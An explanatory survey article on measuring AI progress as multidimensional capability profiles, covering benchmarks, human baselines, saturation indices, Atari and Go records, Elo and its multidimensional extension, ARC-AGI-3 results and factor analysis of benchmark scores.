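# Measuring AI progress along many dimensions: capability profiles, maps and trajectories

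## What it means to chart AI progress along many dimensions

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve faster at some tasks than at others. Charting AI progress along many dimensions means measuring separate abilities or tasks and reporting each result separately, so that readers can see both rapid progress in mathematics and a lack of progress in reading images. The usual alternative, a single line of overall progress, is easy to read but hides these differences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It also reports that the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

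### A system as a point, progress as a path

A capability dimension is one axis along which researchers measure AI performance, such as a game, a skill, a type of task or a research subfield. A system's scores on all the chosen dimensions, listed in a fixed order, form its capability profile. Each profile is a point in capability space, which has one axis per dimension. With two dimensions, researchers can plot the point on graph paper. With ten, nobody can draw the space, but the same arithmetic applies. Testing the system's successor adds a second point and begins a trajectory, the path that successive profiles form. Unlike a change in a single score, each step along this path has a direction as well as a size.

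*A Definition of AGI* (2025) provides data for a real two-point path. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it scores models on ten components worth up to 10 points each. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, has the profile (8, 6, 4, 0, 2, 0, 4, 0, 0, 3), which adds up to 27. GPT-5, from 2025, has (9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6, 3), which adds up to 57. The change between them is (1, 4, 6, 7, 2, 0, 0, 4, 6, 0). Three components account for 19 of the 30 points gained, and three others did not change. The totals alone don't show how unevenly the gains were spread.

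### From test to axis

Most axes come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a set collection of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, distinguishes benchmarks from judgement by people, as in the Turing test, and from matches between systems, which yield relative ratings such as chess's Elo. In his notation $R(\pi,\mu)$ is the performance of system $\pi$ on problem $\mu$, and the usual score is a weighted average over the set of problems $M$:

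$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

Here $p(\mu)$ is the weight on each problem, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the expected value, because a system may answer differently from one run to the next. Replacing the sum with a minimum gives worst-case performance, and replacing it with a maximum gives best-case performance. So even one axis is a summary that depends on how someone chose to combine the results.

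Whoever charts AI progress also chooses what to call each axis. Hernández-Orallo separates task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does a specified job, from ability-oriented evaluation, which tries to measure what a system could do or learn to do, including on unfamiliar problems. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the result justified a very high score on an axis labelled "chess". It is much weaker evidence for a high score on an axis labelled "planning", because Deep Blue's builders designed it for chess alone, and Hernández-Orallo thinks it fair to credit the victory to them. Anyone who labels an axis with an ability should therefore provide evidence that the test really measures that ability, which is known as construct validity.

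A raw percentage is also hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same test. Stanford HAI divides the best model's result by this baseline, so 105% means 5% better than people. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the human average and divides by the human standard deviation, the typical spread of people's scores. Its worked example compares Google's Gemini models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores (1.99, −1.02), far above the human average in mathematics and well below it on the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro scores (2.29, 0.47), so most of the improvement is on the puzzles.

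On that small map, zero stands for an average expert on the mathematics axis but an average person on the puzzle axis, so the two zeros are not equivalent. Combining human baselines across dimensions causes a related problem. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes profiles over ten cognitive faculties, treats scoring above the human median on all ten as a notable threshold, though few people would reach the median on all ten. The map also has little room to show further progress in mathematics, because AIME has only 15 problems and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25 correct answers. A perfect score would lie at 2.50, only 0.21 above Gemini 3 Pro, however much better at mathematics the next model was.

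A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and they must be close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models bunch together well below that ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. Reaching human level does not by itself make a benchmark saturated or stagnated, because models can pass the human baseline and still differ measurably from one another.

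Akhtar and colleagues measure how well a benchmark separates the top models. They divide the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ by its estimated standard error to get $R$, then compute an index $e^{-R^2}$ that runs from 0 (well separated) to 1 (indistinguishable). In the standard error, they replace the number of questions with its square root so that very large tests do not dominate. For a test of 10,000 questions with a top score of 92%, the index is about 0.002 if the fifth-best model scores 80%, and about 0.78, in their "high" band, if it scores 90%. Of 60 language benchmarks they studied, 29 were in the high or very high band.

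That count depends heavily on the number of questions used in the formula. With the full 10,000 questions, the same two-point gap would count as a clear separation and the index would fall to practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their data, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking from least to most saturated barely shifted (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ranking is therefore the better guide to which axes are becoming saturated. Whichever version of the formula is used, a saturated axis on a map stops registering progress where progress has gone furthest, so the trajectory seems to bend towards whatever is still measurable.

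### Three things that can move

A model family moves when its developer releases a successor, as Gemini did above. The frontier envelope is the best result by any system on each dimension at a given date, so it moves when any system sets a new best on any dimension. Suppose system X scores 80 in mathematics and 30 in image reading, and system Y scores 40 and 70. The envelope is then (80, 70), but neither system achieves both scores, so someone who needs both skills in one product has to accept a lower score in at least one of them.

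How X and Y compare depends on the summary used. Their averages are equal at 55, but Y has the higher worst score (40 to 30) and X has the higher best score (80 to 70). If a third system scores (78, 68), the envelope does not move, though for most users this is the biggest advance so far. If X's successor instead scores (90, 30), the envelope moves to (90, 70), but the person who needed images read is no better off.

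Stanford HAI's best-known chart is a frontier envelope. For each of eleven benchmarks, it plots the best model's score each year as a percentage of the human baseline. Different models can hold the records on different benchmarks, so having most of the lines above 100% in a given year doesn't show that any single model beats people on most of the benchmarks.

Research effort, meaning the people, papers and money that go into each subfield, can also shift over time. In a 2015 proposal, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage took up modelling progress at the level of the whole field. Effort is distinct from performance, since a crowded subfield may stall while a neglected one gains from advances made elsewhere, but the two affect each other. *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay by the management researcher Ethan Mollick published in One Useful Thing, describes companies concentrating on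 whatever weakness holds their systems back. It gives mathematics as an example of a skill that improved quickly once it had become an obvious barrier. On this account, the direction of AI progress depends partly on what companies choose to work on.

### Axes, units and systems

Every map rests on a choice of axes, a choice of unit for each axis, and a choice of which systems to plot.

Morris and colleagues describe three sources for the dimensions. Lists of human cognitive abilities are short, with ten to twenty headings, but may miss AI skills that people lack. Lists of practical skills mean more to users but are much longer. O\*NET, a US database, has 232 work activities, and the European ESCO list has about 14,000 skills. Records of what people use AI for matter most to policymakers but lag behind what the systems can do.

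The number of axes given to each subject matters as much as the choice of subjects. For example, two systems might be measured on one mathematics test and one coding test. Over a year, system A gains 30 points in mathematics and 10 in coding, while system B gains 10 in mathematics and 20 in coding, so A's average gain is 20 and B's is 15. If the average also includes three more coding tests, so similar to the first that each system gets the same score on all four, A's average gain falls to 14 and B's rises to 18.

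| | Gain in mathematics | Gain on each coding test | Average, one coding test | Average, four coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| System B | 10 | 20 | 15 | 18 |

Neither system has changed, but B is now in front. A's path ran mainly towards mathematics before, and now 40 of its 70 points are in coding. Including $k$ copies of an axis stretches it by $\sqrt{k}$, so four coding tests double the length of every difference in coding. This matters in practice because test-makers write many tests for popular subjects and few for others. A mapmaker can fix the weights by hand, as *A Definition of AGI* does with its ten equal shares, or look for tests whose scores rise and fall together and treat them as one. The second approach is difficult because scores are highly correlated even between nominally different domains, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks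 can help answer* (2026) reports. That piece leaves open whether one general capability explains the correlation or developers simply work on everything at once.

Units are harder to fix. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, in the way one degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming. If you score 4 out of 10 on a mathematics test and I score 6, I am probably better at mathematics, but it doesn't follow that I am 50% better. A score of zero seldom means total inability, and a full score seldom means total mastery. Elo ratings do have a real unit, the odds of winning, but its meaning is clear only in activities where the aim is to win.

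If Lewis is right, each axis of a capability space could be stretched or squeezed by an unknown amount, as long as the systems on it stayed in the same order. We could still say that one system is ahead on every dimension, or list which system holds the record on each, because both depend only on order. But claiming that progress was mostly in coding, or that progress is speeding up, would require units that someone can defend.

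The path a map shows also depends on whether it covers one family of models, everything on the market or only models whose weights anyone can download. In March 2026, by Stanford HAI's figures, the top closed model scored 1,503 on Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes, and the top downloadable one scored 1,454. That gap is on only one axis. Epoch AI suggests that developers with fewer resources may concentrate on a few central domains such as coding. If so, a map with only those axes would make them look closer to the front than they are. Results also depend on whether a model is tested alone or with a calculator and a search engine. Morris and colleagues consider only models without tools and unaided people, which they call a simplification.

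### Moravec's observation and the jagged frontier

Charting AI progress along many dimensions is useful because tasks do not rank in the same order of difficulty for machines as for people. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers had reached adult level on intelligence tests and at checkers with comparative ease, but that getting them to see and move about as well as a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to people because evolution has refined them over a billion years, whereas abstract thought is recent and people do it badly. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at outlining the objects in a photograph only in the 2010s (Erdil, 2024, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*).

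Moravec also described an early map of progress, a "landscape of human competence". In the caption to Max Tegmark's later drawing of it, reproduced on the web page *AI: The Great Flood*, height represents how difficult a task is for computers, and the rising sea level represents what computers can do. The drawing shows many tasks but only one water level, so progress is still a single number and the order in which computers master the tasks is fixed in advance. In a capability space, each dimension can instead advance at its own rate.

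*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has ever tested the claim. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither group interesting, so they take their examples from tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and a sample picked that way will show a reversal whether or not it holds for tasks in general. The essay adds that computer vision, once a standard example of something hard for machines, had a breakthrough around 2012. This is a good objection to the strong reading of the paradox, that the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for machines. It does not refute the weaker point that a map needs, which is that mismatches are common enough, on tasks people care about, that a system's score on one task cannot stand in for its score on another.

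The current phrase for this is the "jagged frontier", which Mollick writes in One Useful Thing that he and his co-authors coined in 2023. It entered the literature that September in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, who had tested consultants working with GPT-4. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that tasks that look equally difficult to a person can fall on opposite sides of the boundary of what AI does well, and that users have no obvious way to tell which side a task is on. This boundary divides tasks for a given system, so it is different from the frontier envelope, which runs across systems.

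In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Toner gives the example of models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Toner notes that AI capabilities could become more uneven, expand evenly or catch up in weak areas, and expects some unevenness to last even as systems improve. Morris and colleagues define jaggedness as the unevenness of a system's capability profile relative to a human baseline, and propose an index to measure it. People are uneven too, so a model whose strengths and weaknesses matched the human pattern would count as smooth under this definition.

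Researchers draw such maps from game records, benchmark statistics, tests modelled on human abilities, the time people take to do the same tasks, records of research, and observation of AI at work. Games have the longest history, and there is the least disagreement about what their scores mean.

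## Records from games

Games gave AI researchers their first capability dimensions because a game has fixed scoring, people already play it, and its rules can stay the same for decades. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) traces the record from Claude Shannon's interest in computer chess to programs for backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft II. But a single game measures only a narrow range of abilities. In 2013 Bellemare and colleagues proposed the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play games made for the Atari 2600 home console. They liked that the games were varied, resembled problems that might come up in practice, and came from independent designers, so no AI researcher had shaped them to suit a method. The usual selection of 57 games gives a capability space with 57 dimensions.

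### The Atari record

Raw points are not comparable between Atari games. In the score tables of *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), strong agents get about 10 points in Surround and up to 250,000 in Alien. Researchers therefore convert each score to a human-normalised score (HNS):

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

The formula gives 0% to a program that presses buttons at random and 100% to one that equals the human benchmark, but how far scores can rise above 100% varies widely between games. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098.1, the human benchmark is −4,336.9, and the best possible score is −3,272, or 108%. In Beam Rider, a DeepMind system called MuZero reached 27,469%.

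Deep Q-Networks (DQN), from 2015, was the first algorithm to reach human level on a large number of the games. Rainbow, from 2017, combined several improvements to DQN. By 2019 MuZero and another DeepMind agent, R2D2, had passed 100% on 51 and 52 games, but on the rest they often learned almost nothing. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented the first such agent to pass 100% on all 57. They compared it with MuZero, R2D2 and its own direct predecessor, Never Give Up (NGU):

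| Human-normalised score, % | MuZero | R2D2 | NGU | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662 | 4,622 | 3,422 | 4,766 |
| Median | 2,382 | 1,936 | 1,360 | 1,933 |
| 5th percentile | 0.03 | 50 | 64 | 117 |
| Mean, with each game capped at 100% | 89.9 | 94.3 | 95.1 | 100 |
| Games above human benchmark | 51 | 52 | 51 | 57 |

MuZero has the best mean and median, but on its weakest games, such as Venture, it did no better than random play. Beam Rider contributes 482 points to its mean, while a perfect run in Skiing would add only 2. Agent57 leads only on measures that are sensitive to weak games. The capped mean is sensitive to them because it excludes everything above human level, but this also means it cannot show any progress beyond Agent57.

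The last few games were hard for two reasons. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn a first reward, so an agent has to keep exploring with no sign of success. In Skiing, the penalty for a missed gate arrives only at the end of the run, so the agent has to work out which early action caused it. NGU added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which helped with exploration. But it played Surround no better than at random, while R2D2 had achieved the optimal score. R2D2 could beat the human benchmark in Skiing if it was set to weigh distant rewards very heavily, but that setting made it unstable across the full set of games. Agent57 trains 32 policies that differ in how much they explore and how heavily they weigh distant rewards, and it learns which of them suits each game.

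Agent57's profile describes a learning method rather than a single player, because researchers train a fresh copy on each game. The copies passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report the best average each copy reached at any point in training, and they acknowledge that the human benchmark may be lower than what people can achieve. The record is good evidence that the method could learn a 58th Atari game with another long training run, but no evidence that a copy trained on a different game could play it.

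The choice of games also affects the ranking. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) re-ranked 20 agents, including DQN, Rainbow and the human benchmark, on 54 Atari games. Its method, Nash averaging, replaces equal weights with a contest in which one side picks a mix of agents and the other picks the mix of games that is hardest for them. Adding a duplicate game leaves the result unchanged, which avoids the problem of the four near-identical coding tests in the earlier example. The human benchmark tied for first place with the best agents, since every agent in the winning mix gets the same score by construction. Its inclusion in that mix suggests that the equal-weighted average had made the machines look better by including so many games that suited them. The weights depend on which agents take part, so adding Agent57 could have changed them.

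### What a score costs

None of the rows in the Agent57 table shows the 78 billion frames. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, propose treating such costs as further dimensions. They name eight resources: data, knowledge, software, hardware, human manipulation (people's work in guiding or teaching the system), computation, network facilities and time. The usefulness of a system is then a function of its performance $\psi$ and the amounts $r_1$ to $r_8$ of these resources that it needs:

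$$U(\psi, r_1, \ldots, r_8)$$

A large company and a student would weigh these resources differently, so there is often no single $U$ that everyone accepts. In that case, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use the Pareto front, the set of systems for which no other system is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. A new system that extends this front can count as progress even if it sets no performance record.

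They apply the idea to five Go programs from DeepMind. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee are named after the professionals they played, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against professionals, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, and AlphaZero used a similar approach to learn chess and shogi as well as Go. The map has three axes: playing strength, computation, and reliance on people, measured by the rating of the players the program learned from. Over time, the programs moved mainly towards greater strength. AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero form the front. AlphaGo Fan is not on it because AlphaGo Zero was stronger, used less computation and needed no human games.

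AlphaZero is not on the front either, although many people regard it as the breakthrough of the series. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues explain that its advantage was generality, which this map does not show. Each game AlphaZero learned gave some evidence of how it would do at untried games, but mainly at similar board games. Its successor MuZero learned Go, chess, shogi and most of the Atari set, but failed at Venture.

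The Atari map shows only computation and performance. Between 2013 and 2018, researchers first pursued higher scores with little regard for computation, then turned towards efficiency. This shift is uncertain because many papers did not report their computation, so Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had to estimate it. They marked hardware as relevant but unreported for every system in both case studies. These gaps make it hard to tell how much of a gain came from better algorithms, a question that Katja Grace has studied in several domains.

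The two maps also differ in that a point between two systems on the front may be achievable for Atari but not for Go. Someone who switches at random between two Go programs gets their average strength but needs the resources for both. With Atari, they could train one agent on half the games and the other on the rest, and would need only the average of the two agents' resources.

Later work improved data efficiency, but more in some games than in others. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports that an agent called MEME scored 217,587 in Asteroids after 200 million frames, about double what Agent57 scored after 90 billion. In Alien, MEME scored 41,049 after the same 200 million frames, only a sixth of Agent57's score.

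### When one rating fails

The strength axis on the AlphaGo map is an Elo rating. Chess players have used these ratings for decades, and they turn the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning:

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_i - r_j)/400}}$$

A player with a 100-point lead is predicted to win 64% of matches, and a player with a 400-point lead 91%. After each match, both ratings shift in proportion to how surprising the result was. The ratings settle once each player wins as many matches as predicted.

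Suppose that A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If each pair plays once, each player wins one match out of two. Equal ratings predict that total, so Elo rates the three equally and gives each player a 50% chance in every match, although every result is certain. Game theorists call such results non-transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo can reproduce a set of winning chances only if, for any three players A, B and C, the logarithms of the odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A add up to zero. They also show that the ratings depend on who else is playing. Adding a copy of C raises B's rating above A's, because B now has two opponents it can beat, even though B still loses to A.

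Their remedy, multidimensional Elo, gives each player a short list of extra numbers $\mathbf{c}_i$ besides the rating $r_i$:

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \sigma\left(r_i - r_j + \mathbf{c}_i^{\top}\,\Omega\,\mathbf{c}_j\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The ratings here are scaled so that the formula doesn't need the factor of 400. In the simplest version, each player has two extra numbers, $\mathbf{c}_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and the matrix $\Omega$ makes the last term equal to $x_i y_j - y_i x_j$. This term changes sign when $i$ and $j$ are swapped, so one player's advantage is always the other's disadvantage. We can picture $\mathbf{c}_i$ as a point on a flat map. If A, B and C have equal ratings and are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 2, the term is 3.46 for A against B, B against C and C against A, and the formula gives the first player in each pair a 97% chance of winning.

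Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on published results for seven versions of AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. Among three of the eight, each program beat one of the other two and lost to the other. These three were a version of AlphaGo that relied on its value network (which estimates who is winning), a version that relied on its policy network (which suggests moves), and Zen.

| Chance that the first program wins | Observed | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
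|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Across all eight programs, the extra numbers cut the overall error from 0.85 to 0.35. Some of that improvement was expected, because a formula with more adjustable numbers can fit the results more closely, but ordinary Elo could not have described this circle however many matches the programs played. The extra numbers serve a similar purpose to factor analysis, which looks for hidden abilities behind test scores.

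Elo can fail even when the results contain no circles. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are transitive but not additive. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, Elo multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, but A may win only 80%. One number per player is then still enough to rank them, but the gaps between their ratings no longer give the right odds. This weakens the earlier point that Elo has a real unit.

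How much playing styles counter one another depends on how strong the players are. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 programs for each of several games, using search methods of varying depth and including programs that tried to lose. They sorted the programs into layers. The first layer is a mix of programs that no other program can beat on average. They removed it and repeated the search to find the second layer, and so on. A layer with many members means many styles that counter one another. In the real games they studied, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II, the layers were small among the strongest and weakest programs and large in between, like a spinning top. (The StarCraft II programs came from DeepMind's AlphaStar training, not this sampling.) Some games invented for theory did not have this shape. In Blotto, for example, the layers kept growing as play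 improved.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that enormous circles exist. Two Go players could use their early moves to tell each other which strategy they are following, then win or lose according to any table agreed in advance. They could exchange at least 1,000 bits this way, enough for a circle of $2^{1000}$ strategies. Nobody would play that way to win, so the proof is little help in understanding ordinary matches, and records of real play are more relevant. *JiangJun* (2023) examined over 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) and found the strongest non-transitivity at middle ratings. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the spinning-top shape in chess under two different measures of strength.

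A single rating is therefore most reliable near the top of a game and least reliable among middling systems. Beating a predecessor is also weak evidence of improvement, because in a circular game version 2 can beat version 1, version 3 can beat version 2, and version 3 can still lose to version 1. Testing each version against a varied set of opponents would reveal the problem.

### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

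Atari agents were tested on the same games they trained on. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests how quickly a system can learn a game it has not seen before. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets a few controls but no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are deliberately harder and different in kind.

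The score measures how few actions a system needs. If $h$ is the typical number of actions among people who completed a level, and $a$ is the system's number, the score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a system cannot make up for unfinished levels by being quick on the others. The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so a typical person may not be able to finish them all.

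At launch the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The official test stops a system after five times the human number of actions, so any completed level earns about 4% or more. A score of 0.50% therefore reflects mostly unfinished levels rather than slow success. Simple search had done better on an earlier preview of the benchmark. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an untrained program that systematically recorded the states it visited. The program solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels and substantially outperformed agents built on the leading language models.

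Scores have risen extremely fast since then, but how much depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. In one game it solved all six levels, whereas no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% on an adapted harness with both of OpenAI's features. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s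 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. Part of that rise may come from a better harness rather than a better model, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warned about GPT-6's headline score. The ranking of models can also depend on the harness. In another November post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. On the Results page, which doesn't name the harness used for each score, Fable 5.2 has 97.72% and is behind Astra. Scores on the standard setup compare models more fairly, while scores with an adapted harness are closer to what a customer could get from the whole product.

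ARC-AGI-3 also mainly measures one of the neglected resources, experience of the game. Agent57 needed decades of play to learn Skiing. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This is a real change in how AI systems learn games, although the count leaves out everything the model learned before the test. The 99.9% run was also expensive, at $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers cost about $13 per game attempted. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used 64.1% fewer actions. That figure covers only the 25 public games, which the foundation's paper rules out as a valid measure of progress because they are easier and developers can prepare for them.

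High scores on the private games are better evidence about untested games than anything in the Atari record, because developers could not train on those exact games, though they could still train on imitations. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, because Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' number-to-colour scheme when the prompt had mentioned neither the tests nor the scheme. Preparation for one game can also be no help on another. With a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around three of the public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game but stayed at 0% on a different game.

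High scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 were a poor predictor of high scores on ARC-AGI-3. On the Results page, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the profile (96.5, 83.9, 72.44) across the three tests, while Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, has (96.5, 81.7, 2.55). The two models differ by at most 2.2 points on the first two tests and by about 70 on the third, though a difference in harness could account for part of that gap. Several models now score above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, so it too is close to saturation, only eight months after its launch.

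ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and points out that all these games have fixed rules and definite goals. Work outside games often has neither. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. The same model has a perfect score on a test of discovering unstated goals, but that test uses games, which, unlike a user's request, signal when the player has reached the goal.

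## How many dimensions benchmark scores contain

Gaps as wide as the one between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small on ARC-AGI-3 are unusual. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained it. Benchmark scores show the same pattern more strongly. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. That difference is small, so dozens of benchmarks may measure only a few separate dimensions. Researchers have tried to count these dimensions with two related statistical methods, and their answers range from one to four.

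### Components and factors in a small table

Both methods are easiest to follow with an invented example. Four models, P to S, take two mathematics tests and two image-reading tests. A year later, each model's successor takes the same tests and scores exactly 20 points higher on every test.

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Charts | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 47 | 41 | 39 | 33 |
| Q | 41 | 47 | 33 | 39 |
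| R | 39 | 33 | 41 | 47 |
| S | 33 | 39 | 47 | 41 |
| P2 | 67 | 61 | 59 | 53 |
| Q2 | 61 | 67 | 53 | 59 |
| R2 | 59 | 53 | 61 | 67 |
| S2 | 53 | 59 | 67 | 61 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) begins by standardising the scores on each test, which means subtracting the mean (here 50) and dividing by the standard deviation (here 11.2). It then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. The two mathematics tests correlate at 0.856, and so do the two image tests. Each mathematics test correlates with each image test at 0.672.

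PCA then finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always win. If $R$ is the table of correlations and $\mathbf{v}$ is the list of weights, the solution satisfies

$$R\,\mathbf{v} = \lambda\,\mathbf{v}$$

and $\lambda$, called the eigenvalue, is the variance of the weighted sum. In this example the weights are 0.5 on every test. Each row of $R$ adds up to 1 + 0.856 + 0.672 + 0.672 = 3.2, so $\lambda$ is 3.2. Four standardised tests have a total variance of 4, so this general component accounts for 80% of it.

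The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the general component. Its weights are 0.5 on the mathematics tests and −0.5 on the image tests, so P and Q are at one end and R and S at the other. Its eigenvalue is 0.512, so it accounts for 13% of the variance. Of the last two components, one separates algebra from geometry and the other separates charts from photos. Each accounts for 3.6% of the variance.

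Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the scores come from:

$$\mathbf{x} = L\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{e}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a model's list of standardised scores. The list $\mathbf{f}$ gives the model's level on each factor, an unobserved ability that would explain why scores rise and fall together. The table $L$ contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The term $\mathbf{e}$ contains whatever is peculiar to one test, such as odd wording or luck. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that PCA amounts to setting $\mathbf{e}$ to zero, so the quirks of individual tests end up in the components.

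At least two factor models reproduce all six correlations in the example exactly, so we cannot determine from the scores alone which is right. One has a general factor with a loading of 0.82 on every test, plus a mathematics factor and an image factor with loadings of 0.43 on their own tests. Its general factor accounts for 67% of the variance, rather than PCA's 80%. The other model has no general factor, only a mathematics ability and an image ability that correlate at 0.79.

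Researchers also need a rule for how many components to keep. The Kaiser criterion keeps only components with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning those that account for more variance than a single test does. Parallel analysis shuffles each test's scores among the models thousands of times and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all those from the shuffled tables. The example has one dimension by the Kaiser criterion, even though half the models are plainly better at mathematics and the other half at images.

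### Early counts, from 2023 and 2024

The best-known counts of dimensions are out of date, because they describe models from the time of GPT-3 and Llama 2. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of tests, and found three factors: comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, or predicting the next word of a text (31%), and reasoning (17%). Summarising BBC articles had a loading of 0.91 on comprehension, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a loading of 0.96 on reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, so a change in training may improve a model on one dimension while making it worse on another.

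With so few models, the three factors fitted the data poorly. They scored 0.70 on a standard fit index, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. However, a second analysis using a method better suited to small samples found much the same factors. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two closely related models, the two largest versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while the next model scored 1.04 and 23 of the 29 scored below zero. It is therefore hard to tell whether reasoning is a separate ability in language models generally or whether OpenAI had simply trained those two differently.

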